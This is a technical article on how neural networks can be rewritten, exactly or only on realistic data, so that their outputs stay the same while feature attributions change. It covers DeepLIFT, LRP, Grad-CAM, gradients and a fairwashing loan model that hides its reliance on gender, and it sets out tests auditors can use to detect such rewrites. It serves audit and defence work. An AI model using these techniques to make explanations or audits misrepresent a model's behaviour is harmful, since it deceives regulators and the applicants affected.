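# Rewriting a neural network so that its outputs stay the same and its explanations change: how far explanations can be trusted

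## What an auditor is given: a function, a network and an explanation

A bank wants to use a neural network to decide on loans. The network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, which training has fitted to past cases. Because the bank may not treat men and women differently, it submits the network to a regulator together with an explanation. For each applicant, the explanation scores how much each feature, such as income, debts or gender, contributed to the decision. It gives gender a score of zero. Nobody can read the reasons for a decision directly from the fitted numbers, so providers often offer such explanations as evidence that a network is fair. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) uses the example of such a bank to show how this argument can fail.

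The zero may mean that the model ignores gender, or it may come from the way somebody built the network or computed the explanation. Anyone who can edit a network can change its weights or structure without changing its outputs. Such an edit is a *rewriting*, and it changes some explanations, occasionally beyond recognition. The *provider* supplies the model or the explanation, and the *auditor* must judge it. A provider who uses explanations to make an unfair model look fair is *fairwashing*.

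### One function, many networks

A function is a rule that assigns an output to every possible input. For example, the function "score equals income minus debts" gives a score of 2 to an applicant with an income of 5 and debts of 3 (in tens of thousands). The function determines the score but not the steps used to compute it.

A neural network is one way of computing a function. It consists of small units, or neurons, arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by weights, adds up the products, usually with a constant called a bias, and applies a simple fixed operation to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Two ReLU units are enough to compute the loan score. Unit A computes ReLU(income − debts), unit B computes ReLU(debts − income), and the output is A − B. For the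 applicant above, A is 2, B is 0 and the score is 2. For somebody with an income of 3 and debts of 5, A is 0, B is 2 and the score is −2. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z for every number z, the network's output equals income − debts for every input.

Many other networks compute the same function. Doubling the weights leading into unit A and halving the weight leading out of it raises A's internal value from 2 to 4 but leaves the score at 2. Swapping A and B, each with its own weights, doesn't change the score either. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) describes reordering and rescaling units as the two obvious ways to change a ReLU network without changing its function, and shows that some networks allow more.

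Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) use two further rewrites in *Not all solutions are created equal*. One replaces a neuron with two copies, each with half the outgoing weight. The other inserts an idle neuron, with arbitrary incoming weights and an outgoing weight of zero. The idle neuron could respond strongly to gender. If the bank's supervisor looked only at internal activity, they would then find gender in a model whose decisions do not depend on it. Braun and colleagues also applied only exact rewrites to a network trained on handwritten digits. Its internal responses had followed the digit classes, but after the rewrites they no longer reflected the task.

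### What the explanation methods compute

The methods below all produce *post-hoc explanations*, which a separate procedure computes from a finished model. Most produce *attributions*, which give each input feature a number for its share in one output. Here f(x) denotes the model's score on an input x with features x₁, x₂ and so on.

The *gradient* gives feature i the number ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the score changes when that feature alone changes slightly. *Gradient times input* multiplies this by the feature's value, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, which for a simple weighted sum is exactly what the feature contributes. Both go wrong where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Between x = 0 and x = 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, but at x = 2 the curve is flat, so the gradient there credits the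 only feature with nothing. Their remedy, *Integrated Gradients*, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input x′, which stands for the absence of information (a black image, for instance), to the actual input:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example this comes to 1, the whole of the rise. In general the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′).

Two other methods need only the model's outputs. *LIME* runs the model on many altered versions of x, fits a weighted sum of the features to the outputs, giving more influence to versions close to x, and reports the coefficients. *Shapley values* come from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that feature is added, if features are added one at a time in random order. *SHAP* is a family of methods for calculating or estimating these values. An exact calculation requires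 evaluating the model for every subset of features. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) put the practical limit at about 20 features, so practical versions for neural networks use a sample of subsets. They also need substitute values for features that have not yet been added, which they take from reference data.

Other methods work through the network's interior. *LRP* (layer-wise relevance propagation) takes the score as the output's relevance and redistributes it backwards, layer by layer. Under the basic rule, unit i receives the fraction xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ of the relevance of each unit j that it feeds, where x here stands for a unit's value and w for a weight. *DeepLIFT* compares every unit's value with its value on a reference input x′, and distributes the difference in score, f(x) − f(x′), backwards so that the features' shares add up to it. *Grad-CAM* is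 used for image networks, whose later layers hold grids of values called feature maps. It weights each map Aₖ by αₖ, the gradient of the score averaged over the positions in that map, and displays ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ) as a heatmap over the image.

*Feature visualisation* and *circuits* explain parts of the network and give no shares to input features. Feature visualisation searches for an input that activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible and displays that picture as a clue to what the neuron detects. A circuit is a small set of internal parts that researchers credit with a given task, though some definitions are stricter than others. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines it as the minimal part of the network responsible for the task, whereas the glossary in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) requires that the parts recreate the model's input-output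 behaviour on their own. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identifies circuits by experiment. It replaces the values of some components with those that another input produces, counts how often the output changes to match, and looks for the smallest set of components whose success rate exceeds a threshold.

### Three grades of equivalence

"The outputs stay the same" can mean three different things, and each leaves a different set of explanations free to move.

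Two networks are *exactly equivalent* if they give the same output on every possible input. A gradient is a slope of the function, and one function has one set of slopes, so no exactly equivalent rewrite can change the gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients. LIME and Shapley values depend only on outputs, so they also stay the same, apart from random variation from sampling. A rewrite can change only the explanations that use internal values, namely LRP, DeepLIFT, Grad-CAM, feature visualisation and circuits. Not every rewrite changes these. For example, doubling unit A's incoming weights and halving its outgoing one leaves LRP's fractions the same.

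Exact equivalence also limits what an auditor can learn from a model's inputs and outputs. He et al. construct two small noisy networks, one with internal loops and one without, whose outputs have identical probabilities at the moment the experimenter reads them. No number of such input-output trials can tell the two apart, but recording from a single interior unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

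Two networks are *equivalent on the data* if they agree on realistic inputs, though they may differ elsewhere. Suppose that everyone pays 40 per cent of income in tax. A model that uses income and a model that uses tax divided by 0.4 then give every real applicant the same score. They differ only on an *off-data input*, here an applicant whose tax does not match their income. The gradient attributes the score entirely to income in one model and entirely to tax in the other, because it measures the effect of changing one feature while the other stays fixed, which never happens to a real applicant. LIME and Shapley values can have the same problem when they mix features from different sources, and so can Integrated Gradients when its straight line passes through unrealistic inputs. Equivalence on the data, unlike exact equivalence, therefore does not guarantee that these methods explain both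 networks in the same way.

Braun and colleagues added weights to a network along input directions that never varied in the training data, which left its outputs on those data unchanged. They compared the resulting networks with exact rewrites of the same network. When they added random noise to the inputs, only the networks with the added weights did worse than the original.

Two networks are *approximately equivalent* if their outputs, or merely their accuracy on test data, are nearly the same. Two loan models that each decide 900 of 1,000 cases correctly can still disagree about 200 applicants, because their errors need not overlap. The function has then changed even for real applicants, so any explanation may change too, and the changed explanation may accurately describe the new decisions. An auditor therefore needs to know which grade of equivalence the provider is claiming. Matching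 accuracy figures support only approximate equivalence. Identical outputs on a large test set support equivalence on the data, and exact equivalence has to be shown from the weights.

### Changing the explanation without touching the model

Rewriting the network is one way to produce a convenient explanation. Other ways leave the network unchanged, and the auditor has to look for them in different places.

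Someone can change an explanation by altering the input. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, altered photographs imperceptibly. The network gave each altered photograph the same label, but the heatmap shifted to regions that no person would consider relevant. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, steered the heatmap towards a chosen target, in one case a picture of the words "this explanation was manipulated". Across 100 images for each of six explanation methods, no classification changed, and the outputs typically moved by about a thousandth.

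They explain this geometrically. The gradient is perpendicular to the surface formed by all inputs with the same score, so where that surface bends sharply, a tiny step along it changes the gradient's direction considerably. Replacing the ReLUs with a smoother function when computing the explanation largely restored the original heatmap. This kind of manipulation is made to individual inputs, so an auditor can avoid it by choosing the test cases and obtaining them from somewhere other than the provider. That doesn't help against a rewritten model, which produces altered explanations for every input, including the auditor's own.

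The provider can also choose the method. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. A correlation of 1 means that two explanations rank the features in the same order, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. A provider who tries several methods therefore has considerable choice over which explanation to submit, without falsifying anything.

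The choice of reference data can also change the explanation. Sarpong and Commey take the function f = x₁ · x₂ at the input (1, 1). Integrated Gradients assigns ½ to each feature with the baseline (0, 0), but 0 to the first and 1 to the second with the baseline (1, 0). Neither attribution is a mistake, because each explains the rise in the score from a different baseline.

Integrated Gradients multiplies each feature's average gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline's. If the bank compares every man with a male baseline and every woman with a female one, this difference is zero for gender, so gender's attribution is also zero, however much the model's output depends on it. The zero in the bank's report could therefore come from a network that nobody has rewritten, and an auditor who does not know the baseline cannot rule this out.

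### From an axiom to circuits

Concern about rewriting began in 2017, when Sundararajan and colleagues proposed *implementation invariance* as a design requirement for explanation methods. It requires that exactly equivalent networks receive identical explanations, and they were thinking of ordinary training, which can produce different weights for the same function. Two years later, in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) deliberately retrained image classifiers to change their heatmaps, while accuracy fell by only one or two percentage points. In 2020 Anders and colleagues gave a general theorem that a model equivalent on the data can have almost any gradient explanation. Meanwhile, part of the field was moving from heatmaps to the network's interior. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace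 this work from feature visualisation in 2017 through a research programme on circuits in 2020 to circuits in language models. Later papers raised doubts about circuit explanations too. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) describes how retraining can make the circuits in an image model misleading to interpret while preserving its performance. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that, even without manipulation, several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour and one circuit can have several interpretations. In November 2026 He and colleagues added exact counts for thirty small networks trained on one task, all with perfect accuracy: the smallest circuit had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

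## Testing an explanation against rewrites that change no output at all

An auditor who has a network's weights can rewrite the network without changing any of its outputs, then recompute the explanation. If the explanation changes, the method depends on something other than the function the network computes, which violates implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues justify this axiom by the purpose of an attribution, which is to assign credit or blame for an output to the input features, a task that does not refer to how the network arrives at the output.

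### One credit score, two networks

DeepLIFT and LRP both break the axiom, as Sundararajan and colleagues show with a pair of tiny networks:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Suppose that x₁ is an applicant's income and x₂ their debts, again in tens of thousands. Both networks subtract the debts and an allowance of 1 from income, and replace a negative result with zero. In f the output unit subtracts the allowance, and in g the unit that receives income does.

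The two networks give the same output for every input. If x₁ is at least 1, then ReLU(x₁) − 1 and ReLU(x₁ − 1) both equal x₁ − 1, so the two output units receive the same sum. If x₁ is below 1, the output unit of f receives a negative sum and returns 0. In g, the income unit returns 0, so the output unit receives −ReLU(x₂), which is never positive, and also returns 0.

An applicant with an income of 3 and debts of 1 has a score of 1, and the baseline (0, 0) has a score of 0. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line (3α, α) from the baseline to the applicant. On this line, the sum in f's output unit is 3α − 1 − α = 2α − 1. The score therefore stays at 0 until α passes ½, after which the gradient is (1, −1). Income receives 3 · ½ = 1.5 and debts receive 1 · (−½) = −0.5. Since g has the same gradients, it gives the same two numbers.

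DeepLIFT's "rescale" rule gives each unit a multiplier equal to the change in its output divided by the change in its incoming sum as the input moves from baseline to applicant. In f, the output unit's sum rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is ½. The other two units pass their changes on in full. Income therefore receives 3 · ½ = 1.5 and debts receive −1 · ½ = −0.5. In g, the income unit's sum rises by 3, from −1 to 2, while its output rises by 2, so its multiplier is ⅔, and the output unit's multiplier is 1. Income therefore receives 3 · ⅔ = 2 and debts receive −1.

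The same applicant's debts therefore count for minus half a point or minus a whole point, depending on where a programmer put the allowance. Both pairs add up to the score of 1, so checking the total would not reveal the difference. LRP's basic rule produces the same two pairs. The output unit of f receives 3 from income and −1 from debts, which gives shares of 3/2 and −1/2. The output unit of g receives 2 and −1, which gives shares of 2 and −1.

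### Which explanations can move

An exact rewrite cannot change Gradients or Integrated Gradients, because both depend only on the function's slopes. Software computes gradients by multiplying slopes inside the network, but by the chain rule the product is the same however the network computes the function.

Exact Shapley values depend only on the scores of mixed inputs. This applicant has four such scores: 0 with neither feature, 2 with income alone, 0 with debts alone and 1 with both. Adding income raises the score by 2 if it comes first and by 1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.5. Adding debts changes the score by 0 if they come first and by −1 if they come second, so their Shapley value is −0.5. Any network with these four scores gives the same two Shapley values.

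Shapley values match Integrated Gradients in the example only by coincidence. Sundararajan and colleagues note that for the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients credits x₁ with the whole score, while Shapley values give each feature ½. Both methods satisfy the axiom, so the axiom does not determine a single explanation.

The guarantee can also fail at corners of the function, where no gradient exists. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example of max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The two features are equal along the whole line from baseline to input, so Integrated Gradients is undefined. Software still returns an answer, because it usually treats the slope of a ReLU at zero as 0. That answer gives all the credit to x₂ if the maximum is written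 as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, and to x₁ if it is written as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁. Exact ties are rare in measured data but common in made-up test inputs.

DeepLIFT replaces slopes with ratios of finite changes. In a single chain of units, the intermediate changes cancel when these ratios are multiplied, so rewriting the chain doesn't affect the result. When a unit combines several signals, the result can depend on how the network is written. In f, the output unit produces the flat stretch of the score, and its multiplier of ½ halves the contributions of both income and debts. In g, the income unit accounts for the allowance, so only income's contribution is reduced. LRP's shares likewise depend on the values that arrive at each unit.

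Grad-CAM also uses gradients, but it takes them with respect to an internal layer and multiplies them by that layer's values, and a rewrite can change both. For example, suppose a layer has one feature map with two positions, holding the values 4 and 0, and the score is their sum. The gradient is 1 at each position, so the heatmap is (4, 0) and is highest at the first position. A rewrite can add a second map that holds (0, 10) for every image, connect it to the score with a weight of 10, and subtract 100 from the bias. The score is still 4, but the second map's gradient is 10, so the heatmap becomes (4, 100). It is now highest at the second position, where the original map holds 0.

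In *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019) rewrote VGG-16, a standard image classifier, to change its heatmaps. One version produced a uniform heatmap for every photograph and another produced a smiley face, while in theory all scores stayed exactly the same. Anyone who looks at a few of these heatmaps will notice that they never change, so the researchers also built versions whose heatmap varied with the photograph, or changed only when a small sticker appeared in it. These versions are only approximately equivalent to the original, because their scores could differ by up to 0.01.

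### A catalogue of exact rewrites

The table shows the attributions under seven exact rewrites of network g for the applicant with an income of 3 and debts of 1. For these inputs, the income unit has the value 2 and the debt unit has the value 1. Each pair lists the attribution to income first and the attribution to debts second. The last column uses the z⁺ rule, a common variant of LRP that divides relevance among positive contributions only. Both LRP columns exclude biases when dividing relevance.

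| Rewrite | Example | DeepLIFT | LRP, basic rule | LRP, z⁺ rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Network g | (2, −1) | (2, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Permute units | Swap the income and debt units, each with its weights | (2, −1) | (2, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Rescale a ReLU unit | Multiply the income unit's incoming weight and bias by 10 and its outgoing weight by 0.1 | (2, −1) | (2, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Duplicate a unit | Use two copies of the income unit, each with half the outgoing weight | (2, −1) | (2, −1) | (1, 0) |
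| Add an idle unit | Add ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with an outgoing weight of 0 | (2, −1) | (2, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Add a constant unit | Add a unit that always returns 10, with an outgoing weight of 1, and subtract 10 from the output unit's bias | (2, −1) | (0.18, −0.09) | (0.17, 0) |
| Insert a cancelling pair | Add two copies of the debt unit with outgoing weights of 8 and −8 | (2, −1) | (2, −1) | (0.2, 0.8) |
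| Move a threshold | Replace g with f | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) | (1, 0) |

The Integrated Gradients and Shapley attributions are (1.5, −0.5) in every row. The first four rewrites change what an observer sees inside the network but don't change any attributions. A tester who used only these four would wrongly conclude that DeepLIFT and LRP are invariant. The other three rewrites each reveal a different weakness, but none of them reveals a problem in all three methods.

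Two layers can be rewritten in even more ways when there is no ReLU between them. Braun and colleagues describe how to insert any invertible matrix between such layers, followed by its inverse. For example, a network might compute income − debts from one unit for income and one for debts, with outgoing weights of 1 and −1. It could compute the same result from one unit for income + debts and one for income − debts, with outgoing weights of 0 and 1.

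Transformers, the networks behind language models, multiply internal values in their attention layers, and regrouping such multiplications is another rewrite that leaves the output unchanged. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of x₁ · x₂ · x₃ at (2, 3, 4), which is 24. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. The features therefore receive 6, 6 and 12 if the network first multiplies x₁ by x₂, but 12, 6 and 6 if it first multiplies x₂ by x₃.

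The cancelling pair also works on full-sized networks. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) arranged four photographs in a grid and gave each its own classifier, with no connection to the other three. Any attribution to a disconnected photograph is therefore wrong. Before the rewrite, LRP with the z⁺ rule assigned almost no relevance to the disconnected photographs. Rao and colleagues then inserted a layer that passed on the original signals and contained two extra units. Both units summed the activity of the disconnected photographs, one with a positive sign and one with a negative sign, and their effects cancelled in the next layer. The z⁺ rule ignores the negative contribution, so nearly all the relevance flowed through the positive unit into photographs that could not affect the output. The gradient with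 respect to those photographs is zero in both networks.

### Running the test

An invariance test for exact rewrites needs the weights, the code of the explanation method and a set of inputs. It has five steps.

1. **Fix the setup.** Use the same baseline, reference data and settings for both networks. *Causal Integrated Gradients*, a method that also takes a map of how the features cause one another, illustrates why: the proof of invariance in *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) holds that map fixed and varies only the model. For methods that involve chance, give both networks the same random draws, a condition that *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) states for its own attributions. Avoid inputs that lie exactly on a corner of the function.
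2. **Apply random rewrites.** Pick units, scaling factors and cancelling weights at random, and combine several kinds of rewrite. Include at least one that could affect the method in question, such as a cancelling pair for the z⁺ rule or a moved threshold for DeepLIFT.
3. **Confirm that the outputs are equal.** The algebra of the rewrite establishes equality for every input. Running both networks, on off-data inputs as well as real ones, catches programming errors.
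4. **Recompute the explanation** for the same inputs and compare it with the original.
5. **Judge the difference against a tolerance** chosen beforehand.

Computers round numbers, so the values compared in the third step will rarely be exactly equal. In the experiment by Viering and colleagues, scores that should have been identical differed by up to 0.017, and accuracy on the 50,000 test images rose from 71.592 to 71.594 per cent, a difference of one image. They traced this to the 16-bit numbers in their software. An auditor can use 64-bit numbers instead and measure the remaining error by permuting units. A permutation changes only the order of the computer's additions, so any difference it produces in the explanation comes from rounding. The auditor can then set a tolerance of perhaps ten times that difference, which allows for rounding but is still small enough to detect real changes.

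How the auditor measures the difference matters as much as the tolerance. Cosine similarity, a popular choice, can miss a large change in one feature because it is 1 whenever two lists of numbers are proportional. It is 0.99 between DeepLIFT's explanations of f and g, (1.5, −0.5) and (2, −1), and both rank the features in the same order, even though the amount that debts take off the applicant's score has doubled. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose the score 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average distance between the explanations before and after a harmless change. They designed it for small disturbances such as noise or retraining, but it suits exact rewrites too. With straight-line distance it gives 0.59 here, but it would give 0.01 for the same discrepancy if the bank multiplied all its scores by 100. For a regulator who cares about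 one feature, the largest change in that feature's share of the score is easier to interpret than either measure.

You et al. ran this kind of test on two small attention networks that recognised handwritten digits. The networks had the same weights and differed only in the order in which they multiplied three matrices. Attributions from Integrated Gradients had a correlation of 1.00 between the two networks, while those from AttnLRP had a correlation of 0.79. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) goes further, converting a whole network into an equivalent decision tree, which reaches an answer through a sequence of yes-or-no questions. Common measures of feature importance differed significantly between the network and its tree, especially for classifiers. If a method uses only outputs, such a gap must come from the sampling or from how the software treats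 the two kinds of model, because both compute the same function. This is why the first step of the test matters.

If a method fails, its explanations depend on more than the function. The failure is not evidence that this provider exploited the weakness, because f and g are both sensible ways to write the score. A pass covers only the rewrites that the auditor tried, unless there is a proof like the one for gradients. Passing doesn't make the explanation correct either, since a method that gave every feature of every model the same number would pass perfectly. You et al. also compared the attributions with the change in the output when they removed one pixel at a time. Integrated Gradients was perfectly invariant, but its attributions had a correlation of −0.37 with those changes. The correlation for AttnLRP was close to zero.

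### Tests that change the input instead

Two other tests are also called invariance tests, and a provider may cite a pass in one of them as if it showed that an explanation stays the same when the network is rewritten without changing its outputs.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, add a constant to every input and adjust the first layer's biases to compensate. Suppose a bank's score is income − debts, and the bank starts subtracting 3 from every income it records. An applicant with an income of 5 and debts of 3 now has a recorded income of 2, and the network adds 3 back, so the score is still 2. But the attribution to income under gradient times input falls from 5 to 2. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same drop, because a recorded income of zero now means an actual income of 3. If the bank also moves the income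 baseline to −3, the attribution stays at 5.

Implementation invariance does not apply here, because the two networks are different functions. For the input (5, 3), the old one returns 2 and the new one returns 5. A method can therefore pass one test and fail the other. On handwritten digits, Kindermans and colleagues found that plain gradients passed the shift test, while gradient times input and LRP failed. Integrated Gradients passed when the baseline was a black image and the shift was uniform, but a chequerboard shift made the chequerboard appear in the attributions. Guided backpropagation, which sends only positive signals backwards, also passed. But Sundararajan and colleagues point out that in network f it gives debts an attribution of zero for every applicant, although debts lower the score.

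Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, keep the network unchanged and transform the input in ways that don't affect the output. For example, some heart-trace classifiers give the same output when the trace starts a little later. A heatmap over the trace should then shift with it, while a list of the most influential training examples should stay the same. They score an explanation method by the average similarity between the expected and actual explanations. When there are too many transformations to test them all, such as the more than 10³² orderings of the points in a three-dimensional shape, they sample 50.

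Several methods scored below 1 even for networks that ignore the transformation completely. Two of them, Gradient SHAP and feature permutation, use random baselines, which are not transformed along with the input. Crabbé and van der Schaar also found that averaging explanations over many transformed copies of an input restores the invariance. For networks that were only nearly insensitive to the transformation, the quality of gradient explanations dropped sharply. These results do not show whether explanations depend on how the network computes its function, because the network never changes. Crabbé and van der Schaar's definitions also require data with a spatial, temporal or similar structure, so they do not apply to a bank's table of applicants.

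### The case for LRP, and what canonisation leaves out

Defenders of LRP can dispute the axiom. An engineer who wants to know which part of a network caused an error needs to understand the computation, so an explanation that distinguishes f from g is useful. This objection is weaker for the bank's regulator, who wants to know whether a feature affects decisions. Two equivalent networks make the same decision about every applicant, so a difference between their explanations gives the regulator no information about discrimination.

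Defenders of LRP can also point to results on networks that nobody has manipulated. In one study, You and colleagues trained the language model BERT to classify film reviews, then removed one word at a time and measured the effect. On one collection of reviews, the correlation between attributions and these effects was −0.05 for Integrated Gradients, 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP, a simpler variant. In the photograph grids of Rao and colleagues, LRP with the z⁺ rule placed its attributions on the right image more reliably than any other method they tried. Two added units could mislead this same rule, so the choice between LRP and an invariant method may depend on whether the provider has a motive to rewrite the network.

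The practical answer to rewriting is *canonisation*, which converts every network to one standard form before LRP runs. The usual example is merging batch normalisation, a step in many image networks that standardises a unit's values, into the layer before it. This is possible because, after training, the step only subtracts one fixed number and divides by another. If a layer computes 2x₁ + 4x₂ and the normalisation subtracts 6 and divides by 2, a single layer that computes x₁ + 2x₂ − 3 gives the same output. LRP can give different results for the separate and merged versions, so canonisation ensures that it always runs on the merged one. Rao and colleagues merged the layers for their own experiments.

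Software can undo several rewrites in the catalogue in the same way, by deleting idle units, combining duplicates and moving constant units into the bias. Combining the two copies in a cancelling pair gives an outgoing weight of 8 − 8 = 0. The layer that Rao and colleagues inserted contains no ReLU, so merging it with the next layer removes the two extra units. The auditor has to carry out these steps on the weights, because a provider who wanted a particular explanation could leave one out.

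None of these steps turns f into g. Neither network contains batch normalisation, an idle unit or a duplicate, and both already appear to be in a standard form. To recognise that they are equivalent, the software would have to determine that the output unit discards every case in which they might differ. Changing the basic LRP rule to count biases among the contributions does help for this pair, since both networks then give (3, −1). This version of the rule is gradient times input, which Rao and colleagues describe as one configuration of LRP. It is invariant for the same reason gradients are, and like them it is zero where the score has levelled off, even if the inputs helped produce that score. An auditor therefore needs to know which rule was used for each kind of layer and how biases were treated, as well as that the method was LRP.

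Transformers are harder to canonise. They use layer normalisation, which recalculates its mean and spread for each input, so no fixed weights can absorb it. Merging layers also doesn't remove the effect of multiplication order in attention, which changed the shares in the product of 2, 3 and 4. You et al. suggest treating a whole attention block as a single unit for LRP, but they have not built such a method.

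## Judging attributions when two models agree only on realistic data

Gradients and Integrated Gradients pass the exact test, but they depend on the whole function, including its values for inputs that never occur in practice. A provider can usually show only that a network performs well on real cases, which does not determine its values for those other inputs.

### What training leaves open

If everyone pays 40 per cent of income in tax, as in the earlier example, all real applicants lie on one straight line in a plot of income against tax. Training compares the network's outputs with known answers only on this line, so it does not determine how the score changes away from it. The gradient with respect to income measures such a change, because it is taken with tax held fixed. Its value depends on the initial random weights, on the training procedure, or on how someone chose to edit the network.

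An image with 1,024 pixels is a point in a space with 1,024 dimensions, and most points in that space look like static. Researchers commonly assume that realistic images lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions, called the *data manifold*. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) measured how much of a trained network's gradient lies along this surface. They knew the surface exactly for one of their six datasets, because they had used a generative network to produce each of its handwritten digits from ten numbers. The 1,024 pixels could therefore vary in only ten directions. They then trained classifiers on these images and split each explanation into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it.

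The measure is the length of the part along the surface divided by the length of the whole explanation. A random explanation would score about √(10/1024), or 0.1. On all six datasets, gradients scored clearly above the random level but below Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Even for a digit classifier with more than 99 per cent accuracy, the part across the surface consisted of seemingly unrelated spots. In ordinary training, the gradient's alignment with the data got worse as the network fitted the labels more closely. Nobody had manipulated these networks, but their gradients still contained a component that the data did not determine.

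### How far a gradient can move

Anders and colleagues turned this freedom into a theorem. Let D be the number of input features and d the number of directions in which realistic data vary. Take any model g with bounded slopes and any target explanation t, which may differ from one input to the next. There is then another model g̃ that gives the same output as g on every realistic input, and whose gradient there satisfies

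(1/D) · Σᵢ (∂g̃/∂xᵢ − tᵢ)² ≤ d/D

The left-hand side is the mean squared error between the new gradient and the target. For the handwritten digits generated from ten numbers, the bound is 10/1024, or about 0.01. The bound holds when the original gradient and the target are scaled so that every entry lies between −0.5 and 0.5, which does not change the relative importance of the features.

The proof begins by choosing new coordinates. The first d, written u, run along the surface of realistic data. The other D − d, written v, run across it and equal zero on the surface itself. The new model is

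g̃(u, v) = g(u) + t₁(u)·v₁ + t₂(u)·v₂ + …

with one added term for each direction across the surface. On a realistic input every v is zero, so the added terms vanish and the output is the same as before. The slope in each direction across the surface is now exactly the target value. The slopes along the surface are still those of g, and since both they and the target lie between −0.5 and 0.5, each of these d entries misses the target by at most 1. The squared errors therefore add up to at most d, and averaging over D entries gives d/D. On a curved surface such coordinates exist only in small patches, so Anders and colleagues build the model patch by patch and blend the pieces smoothly. They prove the same bound for gradient times input and for a version of LRP.

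The theorem assumes that the data lie exactly on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input. Anders and colleagues expect this to hold for a wide range of tasks. Bordt and colleagues are more cautious about images. They note that the exact properties of image manifolds are unknown, and that the best generative models of the kind they used needed nearly as many internal numbers as there are pixels. If the surface's dimension d is close to the input's dimension D, the theorem guarantees almost nothing, because the mean squared error can never exceed 1 even without it.

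Even a small bound can guarantee less than it seems to, because it limits only the average squared difference from the target. Suppose that D is 1,000, d is 10, and the target has 20 entries of 0.5 and is zero elsewhere. The target's mean square is 0.005, so an explanation that was zero everywhere would satisfy the bound of 0.01 without resembling the target. The construction in the proof is more informative than the bound, since it shows which parts of a gradient a provider can choose. For example, the sum of the gradient over all pixels is the rate at which the score changes as the picture brightens. If realistic photographs differ in overall brightness, the model's outputs on them determine that sum, and a provider who preserves those outputs can only choose how the sum is spread over the pixels.

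### A loan model that buries gender

A single free direction is enough to mislead a regulator, as the loan example of Anders and colleagues demonstrates. Their bank computes a score of 0.9 · gender + 0.1 · income, where gender is 1 for a man and −1 for a woman, and income runs from 0 to 1. The bank then adds tax as a third feature, so the weights on gender, income and tax are (0.9, 0.1, 0). For every real applicant, 0.4 · income − tax equals zero. The bank can therefore add any multiple of this quantity to the score without changing a decision:

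(0.9, 0.1, 0) + 1000 × (0, 0.4, −1) = (0.9, 400.1, −1000)

The table shows the attributions for a man with an income of 1 who pays 0.4 in tax. Gender's share is the absolute value of its attribution divided by the sum of the absolute values of all three.

| Model and method | Gender | Income | Tax | Gender's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, gradient | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 90% |
| Original, gradient times input | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 90% |
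| Rewritten, gradient | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1000 | 0.06% |
| Rewritten, gradient times input | 0.9 | 400.1 | −400 | 0.11% |

Both models give this man a score of 1.0 and a woman with the same income and tax a score of −0.8. A final step converts these scores into approval probabilities of 0.73 and 0.31. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero produces the same attributions as gradient times input, because the score is a weighted sum.

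Gender's number is 0.9 in every row, but its share of the summed absolute values falls because two other numbers are now huge, though they almost cancel when added. Anders and colleagues scale every explanation so that its absolute values add up to 1, a common way to draw such charts, which makes gender's value too small to see. An auditor who asks for the unscaled numbers and compares them with the score would see that gender contributes 0.9 of a total of 1.0.

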